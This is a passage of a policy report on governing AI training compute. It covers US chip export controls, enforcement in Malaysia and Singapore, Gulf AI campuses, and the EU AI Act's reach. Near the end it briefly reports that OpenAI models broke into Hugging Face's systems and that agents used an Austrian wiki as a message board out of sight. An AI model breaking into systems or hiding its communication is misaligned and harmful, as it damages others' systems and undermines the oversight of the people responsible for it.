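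On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List, citing a risk that advanced computing technology would reach unauthorised users or uses. A listing is an administrative decision about risk, so the department did not have to prove in court that any chips had been diverted.

The listing shows how hard such a group is to map. The department placed three of the companies, Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International, in Malaysia. MITI replied the next day that PT Megaspeed International was neither a Malaysian company nor a data center operator or tenant in Malaysia. Tan identifies it as Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary.

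In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs service began investigating companies over possible false declarations in the purchase of servers. The companies had exported the servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone on to another country, contrary to the declarations. In June 2025, BIS officials checked goods, documents and compliance with the stated end use at Megaspeed. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry describes the check as voluntary and says Singapore first learned from it that the US government was interested in the company.

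In February 2026, about a year into the investigation, the police concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence over the declarations. They found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company, so they issued her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

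Part of the problem was getting information from the United States. Singapore asked Supermicro, an American server maker, for information about the transactions and got limited cooperation. Singapore's police and prosecutors asked US authorities for help in July 2025 and followed up repeatedly with the Justice Department and the FBI, but again received little. AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026) reports that Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, declined to speculate about the reasons but noted that law enforcement agencies often have grounds for withholding information. American investigators may have been protecting a case of their own.

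It is also unclear how much Singapore and Malaysia told each other. The Home Affairs Ministry says it sought information from "the US and other destination jurisdictions", and the servers' declared destination was Malaysia. But Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said on November 13 that his government had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States. Both statements can be true if Singapore's inquiry was informal. Singapore held the purchase declarations, an American manufacturer had the sales records, and Malaysia could check the customs entries and the buildings, but apparently nobody had put this information together.

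Malaysia's position changed quickly in November. On November 10, Johari said Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Three days later, MITI said it had not cleared anyone and was checking with customs whether any imported chips had been re-exported. By November 18, Reuters was reporting that Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix, though Johari still wanted to see shipping manifests before accusing anyone of re-exporting chips.

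### Malaysia's response to the November rule

Malaysian banks reacted before BIS had published anything. Banking executives told Teoh for a November 13 story that lenders had halted about half of all financing deals for planned data centers and expected delays of up to six months. The lenders were waiting for clarity from Washington, because a data center can't sell compute without chips. One executive said that "the moment the US launches a probe on you, no lender will touch you".

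YTL Power, which holds YTL's data centers, lost an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion, in the week before the rule, as investors tried to work out how much of its business depended on Megaspeed. On November 17, the day after BIS filed the rule, MN Holdings shares fell as much as 19.35% during trading, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026), which cites The Edge Malaysia.

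The next day, Johari told Malaysian operators that they should comply with the US rule, but he did not announce a Malaysian penalty for those that refused. He also said that Malaysia would inform all 117 approved projects of the requirements once Washington had officially communicated them. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Malaysia was asking the US embassy and trade officials in particular about licensing and about data center services to third parties. The question about third parties concerns the resale of computing power, on which much of Johor's Chinese business depends.

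Malaysia acted faster against the companies on the Entity List. Within a day, MITI said that the Malaysian Investment Development Authority would advise every data center operator not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services. Tan and Mustaffa both describe this as advice, so operators could in principle ignore it. Few are likely to, since the same authority handles their investment approvals and BIS could blacklist them next.

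In Mustaffa's account of the property market a week after the rule, a consultant in Johor said that investors had become more selective but had not left, and that projects with many Chinese customers or no clear way to comply could struggle to find funding. The former project manager thought that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". He is one anonymous source, but his estimate is plausible because the market had contracted for more electricity than it was likely to use.

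Finance mainly affects unbuilt capacity. A data hall that opened in 2025 already has its chips and its loan, and its Chinese tenants can keep using the chips while the owner applies for a licence.

The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Anwar told parliament on December 1 that Malaysia would let Washington require American companies to export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. Malaysia would not accept similar restrictions on companies from China or elsewhere, which must remain free to invest in Malaysia and make chips for their own markets.

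His examples concerned factories, so his remarks were not a refusal to help enforce the remote access rule, and his trade minister had already told operators to follow it. But the rule fits poorly with his principle that a government may set conditions for its own companies abroad, because it uses the origin of the chips to restrict what a Malaysian operator may do for a Chinese customer. If Malaysia applied his distinction to data centers, it would cooperate with restrictions on Oracle and resist them for an operator like Aolani.

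### Singapore's response

Singapore had less to lose from the licence requirement because few of the chips it buys are used there. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on November 17 that the rule would have some effect on shipments booked through Singapore, but that the country could manage it. He was more concerned about chips for companies and data centers in Singapore itself. That day Teo met Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of BIS, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology.

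The prime minister also offered to help the United States check companies in Singapore. According to *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong Pei Ting, 2026), he said a week later that the two governments were working out a mechanism through which "America can do its own enforcement". He added that Singapore did not want companies to use it as a conduit but lacked full information about where the chips ended up.

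Under this arrangement, Singapore does not have to write American export policy into its own law, and BIS officials get into buildings that they could not lawfully enter without permission. The check at Megaspeed shows the main weakness. BIS examined the company's goods and documents in June 2025, but 17 months later the two governments were still trying to establish who had used the chips. Inspectors can count servers in Singapore, but most of the hardware that Singaporean companies buy is in other countries.

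### What a host state gains and loses by enforcing

Malaysia's strongest reason to help Washington is its export trade with the United States. It exported RM198.65 billion of goods there in 2024, including RM56.2 billion of semiconductors, according to MITI. Those exports were worth more than the data center projects Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, and factories employ far more people than completed data centers do. BIS has warned that countries which tolerate evasion may face import restrictions. Malaysia would be better off losing every Chinese tenant in Johor than losing a large part of its American market.

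Helping would also protect the data centers that remain, since their operators need a steady supply of new chips. A reputation for strict checks might bring lighter licensing. Under the trade agreement, the United States "may" take Malaysia's cooperation into account when it administers its export controls, but is not required to.

Host states have little reason so far to count on that reward. Malaysia introduced its permit rule in July 2025 and signed the trade agreement three months later. Singapore prosecuted people over server purchases and helped BIS inspect Megaspeed. BIS still put both on its list of countries with a higher than normal risk of diversion. A defender of the rule could point out that neither country had addressed rentals, though the United States had not addressed them either.

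If the rule were enforced, Malaysia would lose the tenants who use about half of its operating capacity, except for some who would stay for work that the rule exempts. Other customers might take over some of the space, since operators say that demand exceeds supply. But American companies, which are exempt from the five-country licence, could bring in the chips to serve those customers more easily than local operators could. Local operators such as YTL would therefore bear much of the cost of a policy that the Malaysian government had agreed to carry out.

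An inspector who asks tenants in Johor, on behalf of the United States, whether their parent company is Chinese also makes Malaysia's diplomatic neutrality harder to believe. Malaysia has attracted foreign investment partly by not taking sides. In the first nine months of 2026, it approved about RM60 billion of investment from the United States and around RM38 billion each from China and Singapore, across all industries.

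A cap on American developers would avoid some of this conflict. By Anwar's reasoning, Washington may set conditions for American companies in Malaysia, so his government could help enforce such a cap without turning away Chinese customers. But an American developer that rented chips in Johor for a training run above the cap would break no Malaysian law on AI chips, and Singapore could prosecute only if somebody had lied there. Singapore's offer to host American inspectors would help only if the operator had kept records of how much training its customer did, which neither country requires.

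## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia: chips in exchange for assurances

Until November 2026, companies in Malaysia could in practice import Nvidia's best chips without a US licence. Companies in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia needed one, so their governments offered the US government investment and assurances in return for chips. In July 2026 the United States dropped the licence requirement for the UAE's main AI company, and with it the licence conditions that had made some of those assurances enforceable.

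### The campus in Abu Dhabi

President Trump and the UAE's president unveiled a joint AI campus in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes ten square miles of data centers with a capacity of five gigawatts, which G42 would build and operate with American companies. G42 is an Emirati AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE president's brother and national security adviser.

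At full capacity, the five-gigawatt campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Aolani's planned cluster in Malaysia would use roughly 80 megawatts for 36,000 B200s. At that rate, five gigawatts would run about 2.25 million B200s.

The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that will cost about $30 billion. Khazna Data Centres, a G42 company, is developing it, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE* lists Nvidia as the supplier of GB300 systems, Cisco as the supplier of networking and security equipment, and the Japanese investor SoftBank as a backer. The German broadcaster DW says the cluster is for OpenAI and other US companies.

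These descriptions leave open who will own the servers. Ownership would matter in a dispute, because if G42 owned them, it would still have working chips after both American operators left. OpenAI also seems likely to be both an operator and a customer, in which case a cap that relied on operators to report large training runs would rely on OpenAI to report its own.

The partners promised the first 200 megawatts for 2026, enough for about 90,000 B200s and therefore for frontier training. In October 2025, The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025) reported that G42 was on track for that date and expected to finish the whole gigawatt in three years. In December, Kamel's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) narrowed the target to the third quarter. By June 2026 the target had become "before the end of this year", according to TradeArabia's *Largest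 AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). On October 26, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still listed the 200 megawatts as a future milestone with no date. This suggests that none of the promised capacity was running about two months before the deadline.

By then, the UAE had received a first batch of next-generation American AI chips, according to an announcement by Yousef Al Otaiba, its ambassador in Washington, that *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* (Varghese, 2026) links to. The country has between 35 and 58 working data centers, according to industry estimates cited by DW, though few are likely to be built for large training runs.

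The two governments presented the campus mainly as a place to serve users. The Commerce Department's announcement says that nearly half the world's population lives within 2,000 miles of the UAE, close enough for quick responses. But the same chips can train models. A developer that already serves customers from Abu Dhabi would have contracts and staff in place, which would make it easier to move a training run there if the United States imposed a cap.

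### Saudi Arabia's Humain

Humain, G42's Saudi counterpart, is backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. In August 2025 it said it would open data centers with US chips in early 2026, according to AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states. The Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* gives Humain's target as 1.9 gigawatts by 2030.

Humain's longer-term plans exceed six gigawatts, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. In September 2026 the company was trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors, which would pay for about 83 megawatts at Stargate UAE's price of $30 billion per gigawatt. Humain says it is on schedule despite the war with Iran, but being on schedule doesn't show how many chips it has running.

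Humain plans to develop the sites itself and rent capacity to others. In November 2025, it and Elon Musk's xAI announced plans for a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia that xAI would use. As in Abu Dhabi, the US government could give orders to the American tenant, regardless of its power over Humain, the Saudi landlord.

The July 2026 rule did not cover Saudi Arabia, so Humain still needs licences and Washington can still attach conditions to them. (The kingdom has also drafted a law that would let some foreign data centers operate there under another country's law.)

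### What the UAE promised

The arrangement grew out of a deal between Microsoft and G42. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* notes that Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 with the Biden administration's support. The administration let Microsoft sell advanced AI technology to the UAE only under strict security requirements, according to *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* from CEPA, a Washington think tank. G42 had to cut ties with Chinese technology companies and engineers. CEPA says the deal inspired the AI Diffusion Rule.

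The UAE severed all its AI ties with China in 2023, according to an International Institute for Strategic Studies report cited by DW. But Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the UAE agreed to cut those ties in exchange for the chips for the 2025 campus. Either the 2023 break was incomplete or Washington accepted the same concession more than once.

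In the short public terms of the May 2025 partnership, the UAE committed to preventing diversion of the technology and controlling access to it. The two governments agreed to strengthen "Know-Your-Customer" checks, in which a provider establishes who is using its machines. They reserved the computing power for large American cloud companies and "approved cloud service providers". The UAE also promised to match its spending on the campus with investment in American data centers.

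The announcement leaves open which government approves a cloud provider, who may inspect the data centers, and what happens after a violation. It also sets no limit on the size of a training run.

The export licences contained more specific terms. In November 2025 the Commerce Department announced that G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements. US law generally keeps individual licences confidential, so outsiders don't know how the conditions were worded. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026), an article for the law and policy site Just Security, says that licences limited China's remote access to data centers in the UAE, which suggests that one condition covered such access.

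### The July 2026 rule

*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a BIS rule published in the Federal Register, moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a list of close partners that can receive many sensitive goods without individual licences. The rule covers some military items and satellites as well as AI chips.

By itself, the move would have ended the licence requirement for AI chips throughout the UAE, because BIS was no longer enforcing it for countries in that group. BIS therefore kept the requirement for the UAE specifically and exempted a list of recipients:

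- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors
- G42 and Core42, its cloud business
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries

Other companies can apply to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary is supposed to decide within 30 days. Anthropic is not on the list, although it could rent compute from Amazon or Google. BIS also said it would look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati AI investment company.

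If G42 orders 50,000 GB300s for its own data hall, the exporter no longer needs a licence. The exporter still needs one if a Dubai property company orders the chips, or if G42 will pass them on to that company, because every end user has to be on the list. A company that only rents computing time from G42 probably does not count as an end user, by BIS's reasoning in 2009.

Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) contrasts the rule with press coverage that described advanced chips as licence-free for the UAE. The exemption applies only to particular recipients, and BIS states that it does not override separate controls on dangerous uses and users. For example, G42 still may not knowingly supply a prohibited military programme.

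For G42 and Core42, the exemption is also temporary. It expires automatically on April 6, 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS says the two will have to apply to stay on the list if they have not become "U.S. companies" by then, but the rule does not define "U.S. companies". Emirati officials have indicated that American investors would own most of G42, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal story.

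BIS expected the rule to eliminate about 50 licence applications a year, saving 25 hours of paperwork and $950. The companies gain far more, because they also avoid waits that can last months and conditions that can affect how they run a data center.

### The government's reasons and its critics

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) presents the change partly as recognition of the UAE's help in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. It also cites the country's status as a Major Defense Partner, its commitment to preventing diversion and its promise to invest in American data centers. In the rule, the bureau adds that it keeps an export control officer in the UAE and works with local authorities to monitor sensitive trade.

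Leber and his co-authors find it unclear what the United States got in return. The UAE appeared to make no new security commitments and no concessions on its relations with China or Russia. They write that G42 could now buy millions of chips without the conditions placed on earlier shipments. The law permits purchases on that scale. "Millions" is a poor forecast of what G42 will buy, but it is not absurd, since the full campus would have room for more than two million B200s.

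They also argued that Washington had lost visibility, legal authority and flexibility. The loss of visibility is the strongest part of that argument, because G42 no longer has to file the licence applications that regularly show BIS who is buying chips and for what. The loss of authority is smaller, because US export law still applies to the chips and BIS can change the rules for using them.

The November rule on remote access appears to restore a limit on Chinese customers in the UAE, four months after BIS dropped the licences that had contained such a limit. But BIS now depends more on the supplier and G42 to recognise when a licence is needed.

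Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, opposed the UAE chip sales before the July rule. In February she called for the Senate to condemn the sales (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren, Van Hollen, Kim, and Slotkin Push for Vote on Senate Floor*, 2026). In August she sent the Commerce Secretary a letter objecting to the rule on three main grounds (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

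Her most technical objection is that every other country in Group A:5 belongs to at least one of the international groups that coordinate export controls, but the UAE belongs to none and has not tried to join. She also describes the UAE as a long-standing transit point for illicit shipments to China and the Middle East. BIS calls the UAE a regional leader in trade controls, and the Emirati minister Saeed Al Hajeri welcomed the rule as recognition of his country's compliance system, according to Varghese. In these responses, neither BIS nor Al Hajeri explains why the UAE should have the status without joining the groups.

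Warren also cites press reports that Commerce Department staff warned about diversion to China and that the administration overruled them. US intelligence reportedly learned from intercepted communications that China hoped to use its relationship with G42 to steal American technology. The intercepts would be evidence of China's intentions, but not of G42's cooperation. The letter doesn't date them, and they may come from before G42 cut its Chinese ties.

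Warren also objects that companies linked to Sheikh Tahnoun reportedly invested half a billion dollars in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, before the administration granted G42 its exemption. The Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026) quotes her calling the decision a "corrupt deal". The White House denies any conflict of interest, according to The Jerusalem Post. The timing does not prove an exchange, particularly since the UAE's help in the war could also explain the exemption, but it gives a later Congress or president a reason to reopen the decision.

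Enforcement capacity is a problem under either view of the motives. In July, The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department's National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) noted that the head of BIS had called enforcement understaffed. Issuing fewer licences saves an understaffed agency work, but the agency then has to find violations after the chips have shipped.

### What the war changed

The war with Iran began in February 2026, and in March Iran damaged three Amazon data centers, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) quoted analysts who saw the strikes as a sign of a new kind of war. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

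In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in a video with a map of its supposed location. Two people told Reuters that the location was correct. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has also attacked.

Reuters, citing six people familiar with the matter, reported in September that the UAE was revising its plans. The first phase would continue near Abu Dhabi with some extra protection. Four of the six people said the rest of the project would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were considering underground halls, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. They also planned to add missile and drone interceptors, jamming equipment and probably blast-resistant concrete.

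G42 told Reuters that the work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review. That statement is compatible with the reported changes because they mostly affect later phases. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final plan or how the changes would affect costs and dates.

Splitting the campus would make a single very large training run harder but would do much less to prevent frontier training. If the UAE divided the remaining four gigawatts among eight sites, each could still power about 225,000 B200s. Underground halls would be harder to monitor from satellites, and the UAE might be reluctant to admit foreign inspectors to a site that holds military data.

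Investors disagree about the risk. An adviser to data center operators told Bloomberg (*Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, 2026) that local investors were undeterred, while some international ones had decided to wait. The Middle East Institute argues that Iran's attempt to frighten investors failed. Leber and colleagues expect companies to be slow to build while the war continues, and note that MGX has put more money into a data center near Paris.

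The war makes Abu Dhabi a riskier choice for a US developer trying to escape a cap. A missile could destroy the chips, and even a near miss could interrupt power or cooling for weeks. Insurance and hardened buildings will presumably also make computing time there more expensive. The displacement fraction for a US cap would therefore probably be lower than the Gulf's planned capacity suggests, at least while the fighting lasts.

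### What Washington could still do

An American developer that trained above a US cap in Abu Dhabi would break none of the public assurances. It would be the kind of customer the two governments reserved the campus for. Washington would need other measures to stop the training run, and some would work much faster than others. The timings below are rough estimates.

| Measure | Earliest start | Effect on a run already under way |
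|---|---|---|
| Refuse new chips | The day BIS changes its rule | None |
| Order OpenAI and Oracle to stop | The day a binding order takes effect | Ends within hours or days if they comply |
| Withdraw support, parts and updates | Days or weeks after an order | Little for months |
| Add conditions to installed chips | About 90 days, on the November model | None unless the operator fears losing future chips |
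| Persuade Abu Dhabi to cut the power | Once Abu Dhabi agrees | Immediate |

BIS could block new chip exports quickly. It made the July rule without a public comment period, put it into effect the day it was announced, and could reverse it the same way. The exemptions for G42 and Core42 expire on April 6, 2027 unless BIS extends them. Those for the eight American companies have no end date, so BIS would have to withdraw them separately to stop Oracle from importing chips for Stargate UAE.

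If Washington refused further chip exports, the installed chips would keep running, but the threat of refusal gives it considerable leverage while the campus is nearly empty. When the first 200 megawatts open, 96% of the planned capacity will still need chips. Lawfare estimates that each gigawatt requires hundreds of thousands of chips, which only the United States can currently provide. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argued in 2025 that Washington should use this dependence to impose clear conditions on Emirati and Saudi buyers.

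China could not easily make up the shortfall. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* noted that the first announced deployment of Huawei's AI chips outside China, in Malaysia, involved just 3,000 chips. Chinese output has grown since that 2025 article but is still small beside Nvidia's. The threat will weaken as the campus fills up and Chinese production increases.

Orders to American operators would work much faster on installed chips. OpenAI could halt its own run almost at once, and Oracle could close a customer's account. Issuing the orders would take longer, because no US statute caps training and Congress would have to pass one. A president might try to use emergency economic powers instead, but the companies could sue.

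If OpenAI and Oracle left, the building and perhaps the servers would remain under Emirati control. G42 might then restart the cluster for another customer. Leber and colleagues note that G42 has less talent and capacity than the large American cloud companies, so it might need months to run a cluster of that size well, but it already operates a cloud business and could hire people. The order would reliably stop the American developer's training run but might not reduce the amount of training in Abu Dhabi.

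Withdrawing support would take even longer to have an effect. An installed Nvidia chip can run without Nvidia's authorization, and the company says its chips contain no kill switch. The operator could keep using the software it already had, but it would miss security fixes and improvements and struggle to replace broken parts. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year and the operator could replace none of them, it would still have 81% of its cluster after two years. A developer could finish several training runs in that time.

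BIS could also make it illegal to use the existing chips for training above the cap without a licence. G42 would take such a rule seriously because it wants many more chips. But if BIS allowed 90 days to comply, as it did in November, a developer that needed only three months could finish training before the deadline.

The UAE could stop a run immediately, and Washington has leverage there beyond chips because American forces help defend the country. But the United States also needs the UAE, which Freifeld describes as increasingly important to its strategy towards Iran, and it rewarded that help by removing controls. Washington would have to weigh a request to shut down a valuable customer against whatever else it wanted from Abu Dhabi at the time.

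G42's plan to become an American company could matter more than any of these measures. If the change were real, Washington could give G42 orders directly, as it can Oracle, and the Emirati landlord would no longer be a separate obstacle. Changing only the paperwork and shareholders might achieve much less. Sheikh Tahnoun could retain influence over the company, and its staff in Abu Dhabi would still have to obey Emirati law if the two governments gave them conflicting orders.

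## The EU AI Act: regulating a model wherever it was trained

US export rules apply to chips and to the companies that supply or run them, and they become harder to enforce once the chips are running in a country whose government is unwilling to help. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. These rules apply when a company offers a model to customers in the EU, whether it trained the model in Virginia, Abu Dhabi or Johor.

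### Who the Act covers

The EU AI Act's *Article 2* covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". A "provider" here is the company that develops a model, or pays someone else to develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. Owning the chips or renting them out as a cloud operator does not make a company the provider.

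The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. The Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it will apply the law. The Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate language or turn text into images or video.

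The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable and therefore poses "systemic risk", which gives its developer extra duties. The developer can contest this with evidence about the model's abilities. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

About 3,250 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could perform 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, so the threshold is well below the frontier. A threshold this low suits a law that requires reports and safeguards, but it would be very restrictive as a cap on training.

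The developer has to calculate the total compute itself, accurate to within 30%, so it must report the total even if it splits a run between operators in Abu Dhabi and Norway. The Commission relies on the developer to report that number honestly, although it can demand documents and fine a company for false answers.

### A model trained in Malaysia and sold in Europe

Suppose a Canadian developer rents 10,000 H100s from a Malaysian operator in Johor. The developer trains a model for 90 days from March 1, 2027, and plans to sell access in Europe from September. At 40% of peak speed, the run uses about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The operator needs no US remote access licence to rent to a Canadian company, and the training breaks no Malaysian law on AI chips, but the developer still has duties in Europe.

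| Duty | When it begins |
|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, and secure the model and its hardware | At the start of the main training run, in the Commission's view |
| Appoint a representative in the EU | Before the model goes on the EU market |
| Provide technical documents and publish a summary of the training data | When the model goes on the EU market |
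| Report serious incidents | Without undue delay after an incident |

The run would pass 10^25 FLOP on about its thirtieth day, but the notice is due earlier. Developers reserve chips in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before they start training. If the Canadian company finishes its estimate on February 1, it has until February 15 to send the notice, two weeks before training begins.

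A developer must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that a foreign developer must appoint its EU representative before the model goes on sale. Developers of some open models can skip this step, but not if the model poses systemic risk.

The security duty covers the model's "physical infrastructure", so it indirectly affects the building in Johor. The Canadian company would have to secure the servers there, probably through its contract with the operator. If the operator neglected security, the Commission would have a case against the developer but not the operator.

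Some of these starting dates are open to dispute. Article 2 excludes from the Act research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service, but the Commission expects early notice from developers that intend to sell in the EU. A developer that trained a model only for Asian customers and decided in September to enter Europe would presumably give notice then, after training had ended. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

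The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, that is €60 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or order the company to withdraw or recall it. If that company made a quarter of its sales in Europe, losing them for a year would cost it €500 million in revenue, more than eight times the maximum fine.

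### What the Act doesn't cover

The Act does not cap training compute. The Canadian developer could use a hundred times as much and have the same list of duties, though it might need stronger safeguards to meet them. The Commission can order a developer to reduce risks, but the Act gives it no express power to stop a training run.

Under the guidelines, a developer can also avoid the provider's duties by clearly ruling out any distribution or use of its model on the EU market. If another company then builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway, that company becomes the provider. The location of the chips matters so little that a developer who trained a frontier model in Paris but offered it only in Brazil would have few obligations to the Commission.

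Internal use is the hardest limit to define. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act exempts a model that a company develops and uses for "purely internal processes" if those processes are not essential to its products or services for others and the use does not affect people's rights. A developer that kept its best model in California and used it only for experiments would probably qualify.

However, the next sentence of the recital says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". This could mean that these models never get the internal-use exemption, or that they have no relevant obligations until they reach the market. Recitals explain a law's purpose but aren't binding on their own, so a court would start with the articles, which refer to models placed on the market.

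Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, says it is an open question whether the Act covers unreleased models, but sets out several ways it could. In his most persuasive argument, a model counts as being on the market if its developer builds it into a larger system, such as a coding agent, and puts that system into service for its own use in the EU. An American developer whose engineers in Dublin used an unreleased coding agent might therefore have duties under the Act. This argument would be much harder to make if only its engineers in California used the agent.

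Pistillo also reads the Act's exemption for scientific research narrowly. He would exempt a model built solely to study how neural networks work, but not one that a company uses to improve its products. The Commission's guidelines support this reading, since they count a model as on the market if it is essential to a service the company sells. A model that helps write the next commercial release might therefore count as on the market.

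The question became practical in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that a research model available only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the breach. She argues that companies cannot assume such models are outside the Act.

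### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers have had these duties since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit evaluating models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect.

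The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. Mätzler says that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that more than 30 companies received requests. Most had not already been in informal contact with the AI Office. The Commission has not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic received a request.

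Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The next known case went somewhat better, because OpenAI filed an incident report about agents that had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Commission confirmed this in early September but would not say when the report had arrived, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before the company acknowledged it publicly.

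On September 11, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Coverage of the first months describes questions, tests and warnings rather than fines or recalls. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was facing criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said it would keep enforcing the rules.

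Amendments in 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. They did not postpone enforcement against developers of general-purpose models, and *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists new enforcement powers for the AI Office among the changes. The 10^25 threshold may not last, since the Commission made reviewing it a priority for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

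It is hard to tell how many models developers have kept out of Europe because of the Act. The marketing news site PPC Land reported in 2025 that Meta had refused to sign the Commission's code of practice, but the code is voluntary and companies can comply with the Act in other ways. In September 2026 the Commission declined to say which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were available in the EU.

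### Would a sales rule make relocation pointless?

The case for regulating through market access is that a developer gains nothing by moving its training. The Canadian company would have the same European duties if it had trained in Montreal or moved its headquarters to Singapore. If the EU banned the sale of models trained above some limit, developers that needed European customers would have little reason to rent chips abroad to exceed it. The displacement fraction for those developers would be close to zero, even without help from Malaysia or control over chips.

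There is some evidence that this approach works on foreign companies. OpenAI, an American company, filed an incident report in Brussels. By September 10 the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Anthropic's chief executive was calling for outside evaluation that Europe had already largely written into law.

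Filing reports and allowing tests costs a developer much less than giving up a model, however. Suppose a developer earns 20% of its revenue in the EU, and a ban would keep its new model out. If the model raises its revenue elsewhere by more than 25%, the developer earns more by leaving the EU than by giving up the model, ignoring the cost of training. An American developer would probably find a ban in the United States harder to accept. A government could also pressure host countries with trade bans, which is a separate policy.

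The main objection is that a sales rule comes too late to prevent dangerous training. Once the run in Johor ends, thieves can copy the weights, and the developer can use the model for its own research. Pistillo cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. He also notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. A recall can take a product off the European market, but it does not delete the developer's copy, and nobody can recall open weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

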